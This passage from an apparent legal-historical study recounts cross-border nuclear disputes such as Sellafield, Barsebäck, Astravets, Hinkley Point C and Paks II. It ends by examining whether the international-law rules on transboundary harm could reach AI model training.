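In a long, sharp dissent, Griffith argued that the majority had misread the article, because the phrase "on the state of the maritime area" applies only to the first kind of information. He noted that the two governments had hardly argued about adverse effects, since they had concentrated on whether the reports were closely enough connected to the discharges. He thought the tribunal should have asked for further submissions if the point was decisive. He would also have put the burden of proof on Britain, because the OSPAR Convention adopts the precautionary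 principle.

Griffith argued that the reports' purpose connected them to the sea. European law required Britain to weigh the plant's benefits against its harm, and the consultants had supplied one side of that comparison. He would have treated each whole report as environmental information and let Britain withhold any passages it could show were confidential.

Griffith's reading of the grammar is more natural. His approach also considers secrecy under the permitted grounds for refusal, as the convention does. The majority reasonably worried about unlimited requests, but they responded by treating very different items alike. The likely number of plutonium shipments across the Irish Sea, which Ireland had been requesting for years, is far more useful for judging the risk to the sea than the number of employees at a factory.

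The arbitrators dismissed the claim without deciding whether the missing passages were confidential, so the award does not show that Britain was entitled to keep them secret on that ground. Later law also made the definition less of an obstacle. In January 2003 the EU had adopted a new directive on environmental information, which followed the Aarhus Convention and which member states had to apply by February 2005, the month Britain ratified the convention. A neighbour that made Ireland's request today would probably satisfy the definition, and the dispute would then be about commercial secrecy.

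### The UNCLOS case stops, June 2003

The five UNCLOS arbitrators took office in February 2002, with Thomas Mensah, one of the ITLOS judges who had found no urgency in Ireland's request, as president. They opened their hearings in The Hague on 10 June 2003. Five days earlier, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 3* (2003), they had learned of a statement by the European Commission, which was considering whether to take Ireland to court for a breach of European law.

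The European Community had joined UNCLOS alongside its member states, and nobody had settled which of the convention's duties belonged to the Community and which to its members. If the articles on marine pollution had become part of European law, the European Court of Justice might have the sole right to apply them in disputes between member states. UNCLOS's own dispute procedures do not apply when the parties have already agreed on another procedure that leads to a binding decision. Britain and Ireland both accepted that the arbitrators would have no jurisdiction if the European Court's authority extended to the whole convention.

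The arbitrators considered going ahead with whichever articles were clearly outside European law, but neither government could say for certain which those were. They also wanted to avoid two final and conflicting rulings on the same question. They therefore suspended the case. This showed respect for another court, but it put Ireland at a disadvantage because the plant would keep running in the meantime.

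### A second request for interim measures

Because of that delay, the arbitrators offered to consider new provisional measures, and Ireland applied for them on 16 June. It no longer asked for the plant to close, but wanted Britain to prevent any liquid discharges from the MOX plant and to keep discharges from THORP, the neighbouring reprocessing plant, at or below their 2002 level. It also wanted a long list of information, including monthly discharge figures, the volume of high-level liquid waste in Sellafield's tanks, reports of accidents, and daily updates on the position of nuclear cargo ships. It asked that Britain take no step that would undermine a later order to assess the plant's effects. Britain objected that some of these measures would in practice shut the plant for months.

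The arbitrators had to consider the whole period until a final decision, whereas ITLOS had considered only a few weeks, but Ireland still failed to obtain measures protecting the sea. It had to show a risk of serious harm, and its own attorney general had told the hearing that the MOX plant's discharges were "not of a significant magnitude". This concession was hard to avoid because everyone attributed only tiny doses to the plant's own waste.

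Ireland's better argument was that the MOX plant would sustain reprocessing at THORP, whose discharges were far larger. Britain gave an assurance that there were no current proposals for new reprocessing contracts, and that it would invite Ireland to take part in a consultation before authorising any more reprocessing. The arbitrators recorded this and found no clear sign of additional discharges in the meantime. As in 2001, an assurance from Britain made an order unnecessary. Ireland could count the promise as a small gain, since it had wanted to be consulted on THORP's future and had no clear right to be.

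Ireland had most success with its complaint about cooperation. The arbitrators found that cooperation had increased since December 2001 but "may not always have been as timely or effective as it could have been". They attributed this partly to a lack of secure arrangements, at a suitable level of government, for coordinating the many agencies involved. Britain had already offered to review the whole system with Ireland. The arbitrators recommended that the two governments carry out this review and set up proper arrangements, and ordered them to report on progress in September and November. They also affirmed the ITLOS order, which remained binding, but refused to add to it.

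Both governments claimed to have won. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland and UK both claim win on Sellafield*, Britain's energy minister said that the tribunal had "comprehensively rejected" Ireland's request, while Ireland's environment minister called the recommendation an important new development. The leader of the Irish Green Party dismissed it as insignificant. *Ruling in favour of Ireland over Sellafield*, by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, overstated the result by saying that Britain "must now agree" a mechanism for cooperation, which the arbitrators had only recommended. The duty to report was binding, and it probably mattered more than either government admitted at the time.

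### Why Ireland broke EU law by suing

The Commission began its court action against Ireland on 30 October 2003, according to a statement in the Oireachtas (2003), Ireland's parliament. Two weeks later the arbitrators extended the suspension until the European Court had ruled. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 4* (2003) shows that Ireland had asked for this because it saw no way to avoid the European question. The arbitrators kept some pressure on both governments by requiring a report on their cooperation every six months.

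In January 2006 Advocate General Poiares Maduro advised the Court in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* that Ireland was in breach if even part of the dispute fell under Community law (Poiares Maduro, 2006). The Court ruled against Ireland on 30 May 2006, in case C-459/03. Britain, the defendant in the arbitration, had joined the case on the Commission's side and so helped to end the arbitration.

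According to the official summary of the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), Community rules already covered most of what the UNCLOS articles on marine pollution deal with. The Community therefore took on those articles itself when it joined UNCLOS, and they became part of Community law. Member states had promised in the EC Treaty not to take disputes about Community law to any outside court, and the Court found that Ireland broke this promise by taking its case to arbitrators. Ireland committed a further breach by asking them to interpret European directives. It should also have informed and consulted the Community's institutions before it sued.

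The judgment is in tension with the ITLOS order of 2001, in which the tribunal reasoned that similar duties in different treaties are separate, so a claim under UNCLOS concerned only UNCLOS. The European Court did not need to reject that reasoning, because it held that, between two member states, these parts of UNCLOS were also European law.

Ireland could have brought the same complaint to the European Court, because the EC and Euratom treaties both let one member state sue another there, but it never did. The Commission would have had to give its view first, and its 1997 opinion had found that the plant's normal discharges had a negligible effect on Ireland, which may have discouraged the Irish government. Unlike Austria, Ireland had found a court for its complaint, but it lost access to it because both countries belonged to the EU, which had its own court.

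### Withdrawal without a ruling

Ireland withdrew its claim on 15 February 2007. From July 2007 to January 2008 the two governments argued by letter about who should pay the costs of the case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 6* (6 June 2008) left each side to bear its own costs, split the tribunal's expenses equally and closed the case.

No court ruled on whether Britain had breached its UNCLOS duties to prevent pollution from the plant, assess it properly or cooperate with Ireland. Ireland had told the arbitrators that it wanted a declaration showing Britain how to meet its obligations in future, not a reprimand. Such a declaration could also have guided other states, for instance on whether an assessment has to cover the ships that serve a plant and the older facilities that it keeps in business.

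Tanaka, writing while the case was suspended, blamed the convention more than the courts. In her view, the dispute arose because UNCLOS had no adequate procedure for assessing cross-border effects at the start of a project, and she proposed a protocol to create one. UNCLOS members have not adopted such a protocol for pollution from land, and a state with coastal industry would have reason to hesitate. But her diagnosis fits the facts. Ireland first asked for a proper assessment in 1993, before the building existed, and ten years later it was still arguing about which tribunal could hear the request.

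### The agreement of 10 December 2004

While the case was on hold, the two governments worked on the review that the arbitrators had recommended. They filed one of their six-monthly reports on 30 November 2004 and signed an agreement in Dublin on 10 December. In January 2005 an Irish minister told the Oireachtas that the talks behind the agreement were confidential and still under way.

The agreement is a treaty and entered into force on the day it was signed. Its title, as recorded in the Government of Ireland's *Irish Treaty Series* (2004), refers to early warning of a nuclear accident or an "Incident of Radiological Significance". The word "incident" extends the duty beyond the Early Notification Convention, which covers only actual or likely releases that could affect safety abroad. The two governments also agreed to tell each other how their nuclear facilities are run.

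A leak at THORP soon showed why this was useful. In April 2005 BNFL discovered that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved nuclear fuel had spilled from a broken pipe into a sealed concrete cell. Nothing escaped from the building, so the convention would not have required Britain to tell anyone. Yet a neighbour has good reason to want to know that a plant has lost track of so much highly radioactive liquid. The leak also shows a limit of any duty to notify, because it went unnoticed for months and BNFL could not have reported it during that time.

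Several less formal measures accompanied the treaty. One gave Ireland direct access to RIMNET, the network of radiation monitors that Britain had built after Chernobyl. Irish experts can therefore see a rise in radiation without waiting for British officials to decide whether to report it, as Sweden could with its own air samplers in 1986. Both systems detect a release only after it has happened.

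The 2004 agreement allowed the Irish police, the Garda Síochána, and experts from the Radiological Protection Institute of Ireland to visit Sellafield and other British sites. Since the attacks of September 2001, Britain had withheld its threat assessments from the Irish government because it restricted security information to people with an operational need for it. The police could help by inspecting the precautions and reporting back in confidence. A minister told the Oireachtas that they did this in June 2003 and that their overall view was reassuring. Other accounts date the visit to 2004. If the minister was right, the visit took place in the same month as the hearings in The Hague, and the 2004 agreement continued an existing arrangement.

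This solution resembles the one in the OSPAR case, where lawyers bound by an undertaking read the reports that their client could not see. In both cases Ireland had to rely on the word of a few people. The radiation experts were less reassured than the police. After visiting Sellafield in September 2004, they reported as a significant concern that there was still no established framework for judging whether the threat assessments and security arrangements were adequate.

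The table compares Ireland's main requests of June 2003 with what it had obtained by the end of 2004.

| Ireland's request | Arbitrators' answer | The 2004 package |
|---|---|---|
| No liquid discharges from the MOX plant | Refused | No limit |
| THORP's discharges no higher than in 2002 | Refused | No limit |
| No steps that would undermine a later impact assessment | Refused | No new assessment |
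| Reports of accidents and incidents | No further order | A treaty on notification |
| Data on discharges and waste | No further order | Better exchange of information, and access to British radiation monitors |
| Results of security reviews since September 2001 | No further order | Police visits with confidential findings |
| Joint emergency planning | No further order | Cooperation on emergency planning |

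Of the seven demands, Ireland had obtained warning, a good deal of information and some consultation, but Britain had conceded nothing on how it ran the site. Austria's agreement with the Czech Republic had gone further on paper, because it named parts of the Temelín plant that needed work. Ireland's agreement was less open to dispute, though, because it is easier to agree on whether a visit has taken place than on whether a steam pipe is safe enough.

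Ireland's lawsuits probably brought the agreement forward and widened it, even though Ireland won none of them, but it is hard to say how much difference they made. Britain had offered the review before the arbitrators recommended it, and had its own reasons to want calmer relations with Dublin. But it made the offer during the litigation, after years of answering Irish letters slowly or not at all. The six-monthly reports then gave both governments regular deadlines for showing progress.

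### What the Irish government thought of it

In 2009 the Irish environment minister, John Gormley, told the Oireachtas that the measures were valuable and working well. He said they gave Ireland knowledge of British plants that it could not easily have got otherwise, and that the exchanges deepened with each meeting. His praise is more credible than a government's usual praise of its own agreements, because he had little political reason to flatter Sellafield's owners. He belonged to the Green Party, whose previous leader had called the arbitrators' recommendation insignificant in 2003.

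As evidence, he cited the radiation institute's visits under the arrangement, but it had made only two, one to Sellafield and one to the Wylfa power station in north Wales. He also said that the tribunal had "ordered" the review of cooperation, which it had only recommended.

In the same statement Gormley repeated that Sellafield posed a real risk to Ireland and that Britain should close it in a safe and orderly way. The agreement had achieved nothing towards closing it. Ministers had reported in 2005 that Britain considered the site safe and its discharges harmless, and regular meetings had not changed that position. The measures helped Ireland understand the risk and prepare for an accident. They made an accident at most slightly less likely, because operators who expect foreign visitors may take more care.

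Better information can still change how large a risk appears. In 2012 the Irish government published a study of possible accidents at Sellafield, carried out by international experts with British cooperation. It concluded that a release from the site would cause no observable health effects in Ireland, although it could do economic damage. Ten years earlier, Ireland had told ITLOS that a release from Sellafield's waste tanks could be far worse than Chernobyl. Both claims can be true, because an accident could be disastrous in Cumbria without being so in Dublin, but the study gave Irish citizens a much clearer idea of their own danger than any of the pleadings had.

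### The plant closes, 2011

The MOX plant failed as a business. Its complicated automated production lines never worked reliably, and BNFL had to buy fuel from competitors to meet some of its contracts. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body that had owned Sellafield since 2005, negotiated a rescue plan with Japanese utilities, the plant's remaining customers. Then the Fukushima accident of March 2011 shut down much of Japan's nuclear industry.

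On 3 August 2011 the authority announced that it would close the plant as soon as practicable, to spare British taxpayers further losses. The plant had made 13.8 tonnes of fuel in almost ten years, an amount that should have taken about six weeks at its design rate of 120 tonnes a year. It had cost roughly £1.4 billion to build and run, whereas ministers in 2001 had forecast an operating profit of about £200 million.

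The British ministers' economic case had rested on figures in the consultants' reports that Ireland could not see, such as the plant's capacity, how long it would take to reach that capacity, and its chances of winning contracts. Ireland had said in 2001 that nobody could judge whether the plant was justified without these figures. The outcome supports Ireland's complaint, but it does not prove that publishing the figures would have stopped the plant. The consultants had the full figures and still endorsed the project, and an outside economist might not have foreseen how badly the machinery would work.

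Ireland's legal action had ended three years before the MOX plant closed, and the authority gave only commercial reasons for the closure. An exposed state therefore cannot cite the plant as an example of a neighbour's lawsuit causing a closure.

### The arrangements in 2025–2026

The reprocessing at Sellafield, which had worried Ireland more than the MOX plant, has also ended. THORP stopped in November 2018 after completing its contracts, and the site's last reprocessing plant stopped in July 2022. In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise its roughly 140 tonnes of civil plutonium for eventual burial, abandoning the idea of turning it into fuel. Britain expects the cleanup of the site to last until about 2125, and some of the most dangerous liquid waste is still there.

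The 2004 agreement remains in force, and officials from the two countries still meet. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency took over the radiation institute's work in 2014. The officials will soon have new plants to discuss as well as old waste, because in November 2025 the British government chose Wylfa, across the Irish Sea from Ireland, as the site for its first small modular reactors.

The agreement is between Ireland and Britain alone, so Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 did not affect it. Brexit did remove the main obstacle to the UNCLOS case, because the European Court's 2006 ruling concerned a dispute between two member states. Ireland has not tried to take Britain to arbitration over pollution of the Irish Sea since Brexit. It probably could, but it would have to consult the European Commission first, and the EU might insist on bringing the case itself.

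## Other nuclear neighbours: closures, assessments and lawsuits, 1999–2026

Between 1999 and 2009, Sweden, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria shut ten reactors that other countries wanted closed, though neither Austria nor Ireland got its neighbour to close a plant. Other neighbours have contested new plants through the Espoo Convention on impact assessment, EU subsidy rules and, in Lithuania's case, a refusal to buy the electricity.

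### Barsebäck, opposite Copenhagen

Sweden started two 600-megawatt reactors at Barsebäck in 1975 and 1977. The plant was 30 kilometres from Malmö and only 20 from Copenhagen, according to *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The Danish parliament ruled out nuclear power in Denmark in 1985, although Danish consumers were getting some of Barsebäck's electricity through a cable under the strait.

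Danish opposition to the plant lasted more than twenty years (Meyer, *Denmark*, 2019). Danish and Swedish protesters marched to it every year from 1976. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, campaigners collected about 320,000 signatures asking the Danish prime minister to demand the plant's closure. A joint Danish-Swedish parliamentary commission examined the plant in 1983–84, and the Danish parliament took up the matter again in a motion after Chernobyl. Denmark never sued Sweden, although both countries accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

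Sweden had its own reasons to close reactors. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament decided to end nuclear power by 2010. In 1988 it planned to start with one reactor at Barsebäck and one at Ringhals, further up the west coast, but it dropped that timetable in 1991. In February 1997 the governing Social Democrats agreed with the Centre and Left parties to close both Barsebäck reactors. Lönnroth (2006), in *Tjernobyl plus 20*, attributes the deal to the government's wider co-operation with the anti-nuclear Centre Party, especially on the budget. His account of the closure doesn't mention Denmark. Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, attributes both shutdowns simply to "political decisions" in *General data in accordance with the requirements in Article 37* (2019).

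The best evidence of Danish influence is the choice of plant. Sweden's phase-out act, *Lag om kärnkraftens avveckling* (1997), required ministers to consider a reactor's geographical location first when deciding when it should close, and then its age, design and importance to the energy system. Location counted heavily against Barsebäck, though its closeness to Malmö gave Swedish politicians a reason to care even if Copenhagen had not been nearby. After the first reactor closed, Denmark pressed for the second to close too. Nuclear Engineering International describes Sweden's confirmation that unit 2 would close as a response to Danish calls. After meeting the Danish energy minister, his Swedish counterpart said the aim was to close it by 2003 at the latest, but it ran until May 2005.

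Meyer plausibly links the closure to Danish and Swedish protest together, but the timing followed Swedish coalition politics much more closely than anything Denmark did. Danish pressure probably influenced which reactors Sweden closed first much more than whether it closed any.

Closing a licensed plant was also slow and expensive. The Swedish government's *Godkännande av avtal om ersättning i samband med stängning av Barsebäcksverket, m.m* (2000) describes how ministers ordered Barsebäck's unit 1 to stop by the end of June 1998. The plant's owner, a subsidiary of the utility Sydkraft, challenged the order in Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, which suspended it in May. In June 1999 the court upheld the closure but gave the company until the end of November, and the reactor shut down on the 30th.

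The phase-out act entitled owners to compensation on the same principles as for expropriated property, assuming a reactor could run for 40 years. Sydkraft wanted generating capacity as well as money. The state-owned utility Vattenfall began supplying Sydkraft with equivalent power from Ringhals on the day unit 1 closed, and Sydkraft also received a 25.8 per cent stake in Ringhals. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government paid Vattenfall 2.65 billion kronor for the stake. The World Nuclear Association puts total compensation at 5.7 billion kronor for unit 1 and 5.6 billion for unit 2, or roughly €1.2 billion for both. Swedish taxpayers bore the cost, with no contribution from Denmark.

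Sweden's total nuclear capacity hardly fell. Lönnroth notes that by 2006, expansion at the three remaining plants had largely made up for the loss of Barsebäck. Copenhagen still benefited, because those plants were much further away, but the benefit may not be permanent. DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025) reports that local politicians were looking into a new plant on the site while the old one was still being demolished.

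### Closures as a condition of EU entry

The other eight reactors were Soviet designs that Western governments considered too dangerous to keep running. Ignalina in Lithuania had two Chernobyl-type reactors, each larger than those at Chernobyl. The two at Bohunice V1 in Slovakia and the four oldest at Kozloduy in Bulgaria were early pressurised-water reactors without full containment.

G7 leaders began pressing for closures in 1992. They set up a fund for urgent safety work, and Bulgaria and Lithuania had to accept conditions on their reactors' future to receive grants. The European Commission then tied progress toward EU membership to closure dates. In October 1999 it recommended opening talks with Bulgaria only if the government agreed to acceptable dates for Kozloduy by the end of the year. Slovakia and Lithuania made their commitments in the same months.

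| Plant | Closing dates | EU decommissioning money budgeted for 2014–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 | About €1 billion |
| Bohunice V1, units 1 and 2 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 | About €280 million |
| Kozloduy 1 to 4 | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 | About €360 million |

Including earlier payments, EU support for the three programmes reached about €3.8 billion by 2020. Lithuania needed the most help because Ignalina had supplied around 70 per cent of its electricity. Its accession terms acknowledged that decommissioning costs were out of proportion to the country's size and wealth.

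Austria campaigned against Bohunice, which is closer to Vienna than Temelín is. Sweden, across the Baltic from Ignalina, had experienced Chernobyl's fallout and paid for a large programme to make reactors of that type safer, but its money went into improving Ignalina while it ran. The EU as a whole set the condition that closed the plant, and Lithuania's nearest neighbours, Latvia and Belarus, were not then members.

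Austria got so much less at Temelín because what the EU agreed on was the design of the older reactors. Western experts thought that these, unlike Temelín, could not reach an acceptable standard at reasonable cost. Slovakia and Bulgaria, which had spent heavily on their own plants, disputed this judgment of them, and in 2002 an IAEA mission reported favourably on the improvements at Kozloduy 3 and 4. Bulgaria still shut both units hours before it joined the EU on 1 January 2007. The evidence on those two reactors was more mixed than the accession terms suggest, but Bulgaria was in a poor position to argue while it was a candidate for membership.

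Unlike the Temelín commitments, the closure dates for units still running were written into the accession treaties, so the Commission could enforce them in court after the countries joined. In January 2009, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, and the Slovak government announced that it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier. The Commission warned that this would break the treaty, and the gas returned before Slovakia restarted the reactor. Lithuania also tried to keep Ignalina open longer. In an October 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters backed an extension, but turnout fell just short of the required half, and unit 2 closed on the agreed date.

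### How an Espoo assessment works

A country with no membership to offer can still ask for an assessment. Under the Espoo Convention, a government that plans a listed project, such as a reactor, must check whether it is likely to cause significant harm across a border. If so, the procedure has five steps:

1. The state of origin notifies the states that may be affected, no later than it informs its own public. They decide whether to take part.
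2. It prepares documents on the project's likely effects, ways to reduce them and reasonable alternatives. Where appropriate, these include not building at all.
3. The public in the affected states can comment, with an opportunity equivalent to that of the public at home.
4. The governments consult on the alternatives and on measures to reduce the harm.
5. The state of origin takes "due account" of the comments and consultations, makes its decision, and sends it to the affected states with reasons.

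The fifth step leaves the decision to the state of origin. If that state skips a step, another party can complain to the convention's Implementation Committee, a small body drawn from the member countries, which can also act on information from citizens. The committee sends its findings to a meeting of all the parties for endorsement, but it cannot suspend a building permit or impose a fine. Under the convention, a court or arbitrators can issue a binding ruling on a dispute only if both states have accepted that form of settlement.

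### Astravets and Lithuania's boycott

Belarus built its first nuclear plant at Astravets, about 20 kilometres from the Lithuanian border and less than 50 from Vilnius. Russia supplied two modern reactors and lent most of the money for the project. In June 2011 Lithuania, which was decommissioning its Ignalina plant, complained to the Implementation Committee that Belarus had not assessed the project properly.

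In 2014 the parties endorsed a finding that Belarus had broken the convention in how it consulted Lithuania and reached its decision. Workers had poured the first concrete in November 2013. In February 2019 the parties found a further breach, because Belarus had not adequately explained why it preferred Astravets to the other sites it had considered. The choice of site was central to Lithuania's complaint, since a plant further east would have endangered Vilnius less. But by then the first reactor was almost finished, and it was too late to change the site. Belarus did let European regulators review the plant's resistance to extreme events, and they recommended improvements.

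Lithuania also acted unilaterally. In 2017 its parliament passed a law to keep electricity from unsafe foreign nuclear plants off the Lithuanian market, and declared the Astravets plant unsafe. Lithuania stopped commercial electricity trade with Belarus on 3 November 2020, the day the plant's first reactor began supplying the grid.

The boycott was hard to enforce because the Baltic states' power grids were still synchronised with those of Belarus and Russia, and electricity from Astravets could cross the border whatever the contracts said. Latvia and Estonia also continued to buy Russian electricity for a time, and Lithuania suspected that some of it came from Belarus. The three countries ended commercial imports from Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and disconnected from the shared system in February 2025.

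Lithuania's boycott of the plant's electricity made the plant less profitable for Belarus, which had hoped to export some of its output, but did not make an accident less likely. The second reactor at Astravets started in 2023, and Belarus used more of the electricity at home, including for heating. A boycott announced before construction might have had more effect, but the Belarusian government wanted the plant for political reasons and its own electricity supply as well as export income.

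### Hinkley Point C and the unlikely accident

Britain approved two large reactors at Hinkley Point, on the Bristol Channel, in March 2013 without formally notifying other states. Its planning authorities had concluded that significant effects abroad were not likely. The Irish heritage organisation An Taisce challenged this in the English courts under EU and British rules on cross-border environmental assessment. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in 2014. It accepted that a severe accident was so improbable, given Britain's system of nuclear regulation, that ministers could leave it out when deciding whether harm abroad was likely.

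The Implementation Committee reached the opposite conclusion in 2016, after a complaint from a member of the German parliament. It reasoned that Britain could not rule out significant harm abroad from a major accident, even a very unlikely one, and so should have notified the states that such an accident might affect.

The Court of Appeal's approach fits the ordinary meaning of "likely", but it would exempt almost every nuclear plant with a competent regulator from cross-border assessment, even though the convention expressly lists reactors. Their routine discharges alone would rarely justify listing them. The committee's reading is better for notification, which costs little compared with a reactor. It would be less convincing as a reason to refuse a licence, because it does not establish how much weight a tiny probability should have in the final decision.

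The committee asked Britain to consider halting work while it found out which countries wanted to be consulted. Britain wrote to the other parties and let those that responded comment, but construction continued. The parties endorsed the finding of a breach in February 2019. The finding had more effect on later projects. When Britain considered a similar plant at Sizewell, on the North Sea coast, it notified other European states before deciding, which gave them a chance to comment. Britain still approved the plant.

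### Austria's suits over state aid

Austria also challenged the financing of Hinkley Point C. EU law generally forbids subsidies that distort competition unless the European Commission approves them, and any member state can challenge an approval in the EU's courts. In October 2014 the Commission approved British support for the plant that included a guaranteed electricity price for 35 years. Austria argued that promoting nuclear power was not a shared EU objective and that the aid conflicted with environmental principles, including the precautionary principle.

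The European Court of Justice finally rejected the case in September 2020. It held that aid for an economic activity need not serve an objective common to all member states, and that each state may choose nuclear power as part of its energy supply. It also held that the environmental principles Austria cited do not rule out aid for nuclear plants in every case. Austria therefore lost its broad argument that nuclear power was unworthy of support. But the Court confirmed that the Commission may not approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law, which left room for a challenge based on a specific breach.

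Austria's case over Paks II, two reactors planned beside an existing Hungarian plant, relied on such a point. Hungary had awarded the construction contract to a Russian company without inviting other bids, under a 2014 agreement with Moscow. Russia offered a €10 billion credit line, and Hungary was to add €2.5 billion and hand the finished reactors to a state-owned company free of charge. The Commission approved this as aid in March 2017. The EU's General Court dismissed Austria's challenge in November 2022, and Austria appealed.

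On 11 September 2025 the higher court annulled the approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission's decision to approve aid* (2025) summarises its two main reasons. First, building the reactors was part of the aid, and the direct award was "inextricably linked" to it, so the Commission had to check whether the award complied with the rules on public contracts. An open tender could have changed the price and the design, and so the size of the subsidy. Second, the Commission had said that the award was lawful without explaining why, referring only to an earlier investigation of Hungary that it had closed.

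The Court did not find that Hungary had broken the procurement rules, and it made no finding about safety, but the ruling still set the project back. Energiaklub's *The EU Court of Justice Overturns State Aid for Paks II* explains that the Commission must conduct a new procedure and examine the missing tender. Hungarian Conservative's *Energy or Energy Crisis?* stresses that the judgment imposes nothing directly on Hungary, but accepts that the Commission would have to prohibit the aid if it found a breach. EU law also bars a government from paying new aid until the Commission approves it, so any further state funding carries a legal risk.

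Hungary nevertheless poured the first concrete in February 2026. In August, *Ráég Paks 2 Orbán rendszerére* (Martényi, 2026), a newspaper column, still described the award of the contract without competition as unlawful. It blamed years of delay on Viktor Orbán, who was prime minister when Hungary signed the contract. Austria had shown that a neighbour can make a nuclear project legally insecure, but its victory had not stopped construction.

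### What the neighbours could withhold

| Case | Source of pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barsebäck | Danish protest and diplomacy, added to a Swedish phase-out | Closed, at Swedish expense |
| Ignalina, Bohunice V1, Kozloduy 1–4 | EU membership and money | Closed on agreed dates |
| Astravets | Espoo complaint, then a closed market | Breaches found and sales lost, but both reactors run |
| Hinkley Point C | Espoo complaint and a suit over aid | Late consultation; aid upheld |
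| Paks II | Suit over aid | Approval annulled; construction started anyway |

EU membership was the strongest of these levers, but it worked best when the existing members acted together, which they had not done over Temelín. The members also paid much of the cost of the closures, which made the closures easier for the candidates to accept and for the EU to demand. Sweden compensated its own utilities on a similar scale. No government in these cases closed a working plant for a neighbour's sake without financial help or a political reason of its own.

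A state could use courts and committees even against a government that wanted nothing from it. Austria won its case although the Commission, Hungary, the Czech Republic, France and Poland all opposed it. But Austria had to find a rule that the project might have broken, and the rule it found was about tenders, not accidents. If the Commission now justifies the contract properly, or Hungary corrects the fault, the same reactors can go ahead at the same distance from Austria.

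The age of the plants also mattered. All ten reactors that closed had produced electricity for more than twenty years, so their owners had already recovered much of the investment. Temelín, the Sellafield MOX plant, Astravets, Hinkley Point C and Paks II were new or unfinished when neighbours challenged them and had yet to earn most of their expected income. None of those challenges stopped the project.

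## Whether the rules on cross-border harm reach AI, 2001–2026

The states that opposed Temelín, Sellafield and Astravets relied mostly on agreements about reactors, the sea or impact assessment. Governments wrote none of these with AI in mind, so a state worried about a model being trained abroad would have to rely on general rules about cross-border harm. The fullest version of those rules is the nineteen articles that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists, completed in 2001. The Commission hoped that states would turn the articles into a treaty, but states have not done so. According to Pemmaraju, who led the last stage of the drafting, the General Assembly merely took note of them. The articles carry weight because the International Court of Justice has since treated several of the same duties as general international law.

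### Permits, notice and a six-month wait

The International Law Commission's (2001) articles on cross-border harm, published with a commentary, apply to lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another state. The state of origin must require a permit for every such activity, including those of private companies. Existing operators also need a permit, as does anyone planning a major change, such as the large-scale use of a new technology. The state of origin must base its permit decisions on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

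If the assessment finds a risk, the government must notify the exposed states, send them the technical information behind the finding, and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. Any of the states can then ask for consultations. The states should weigh the activity's benefits against the possible harm and consider whether there are safer alternatives. They should also consider whether the exposed state would help pay for precautions, and how strictly it regulates the same activity at home. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the exposed state's interests into account. According to the commentary, any other rule would give the exposed state a veto.

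An exposed state that has received no notice can request it under Article 11. It must have reasonable grounds and document them, because a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" is not enough. The state of origin must then either give notice or explain in writing why it need not, and it must consult if the other state is still dissatisfied. During these talks the exposed state can ask for precautions and, "where appropriate", for the activity to be suspended for a reasonable period, which is the closest any of the articles comes to a right to a halt.

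The state of origin may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. Even then it should disclose as much as it can, for instance the general nature of the risk and the kind of harm to expect. If the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can insist on a three-person fact-finding commission. They must consider its report in good faith but need not follow it.

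The articles cover an activity only if it meets two conditions. First, the risk must be large enough, judged by probability and severity together. A high probability of significant harm qualifies, as does "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", a description that fits a nuclear reactor well. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not qualify. Second, the harm must come about through the activity's "physical consequences", which is much harder to establish in a claim about AI.

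### What the International Court has confirmed

In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice (2010) ruled on two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before approving such projects, but Uruguay issued the first environmental permits, in October 2003 and February 2005, without doing so. Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans. The Court held that information from a company cannot replace notice from the government, and that following its own law did not excuse Uruguay.

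Argentina won little in practice. The International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, but considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy. It found no breach of the duty to protect the river, and it did not order Uruguay to dismantle a mill that had by then been running for more than two years.

The judgment mattered more for other states, because the Court went beyond the river treaty. It held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. It also held that an "understanding" between two foreign ministers, recorded only in the commission's minutes, was binding to the extent that the two governments had consented to it. The second holding would have helped Austria's argument that the Czech promises on Temelín were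 more than political, and it may matter for informal deals about AI.

Five years later, in its *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) on a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the principle applies to any proposed activity, not only industrial ones, that may cause significant harm abroad. A state must first find out whether there is such a risk. If there is, it must carry out a full assessment. If that confirms the risk, it must notify the other state and consult with it where necessary to decide on precautions.

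Costa Rica objected to Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River, but experts on both sides agreed that it would not significantly reduce the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River. The Court so concluded that Nicaragua had no duty to assess the project's effects abroad, notify Costa Rica or consult it. Nicaragua in turn objected to Costa Rica's road along the San Juan. The Court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's effects before building it, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. A state can therefore break the duty to assess without causing significant harm, which answers the question that divided the Commission's rapporteurs in the 1980s and 1990s.

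The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 also extended the duty of prevention to climate change. Several governments had argued that the duty did not fit a problem caused by the combined emissions of the whole world, and the Court rejected that argument. It also held that the climate treaties had not replaced the customary duty, as the law firm Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains. The Court described the duty as owed to the international community as a whole. The judges adopted the opinion unanimously.

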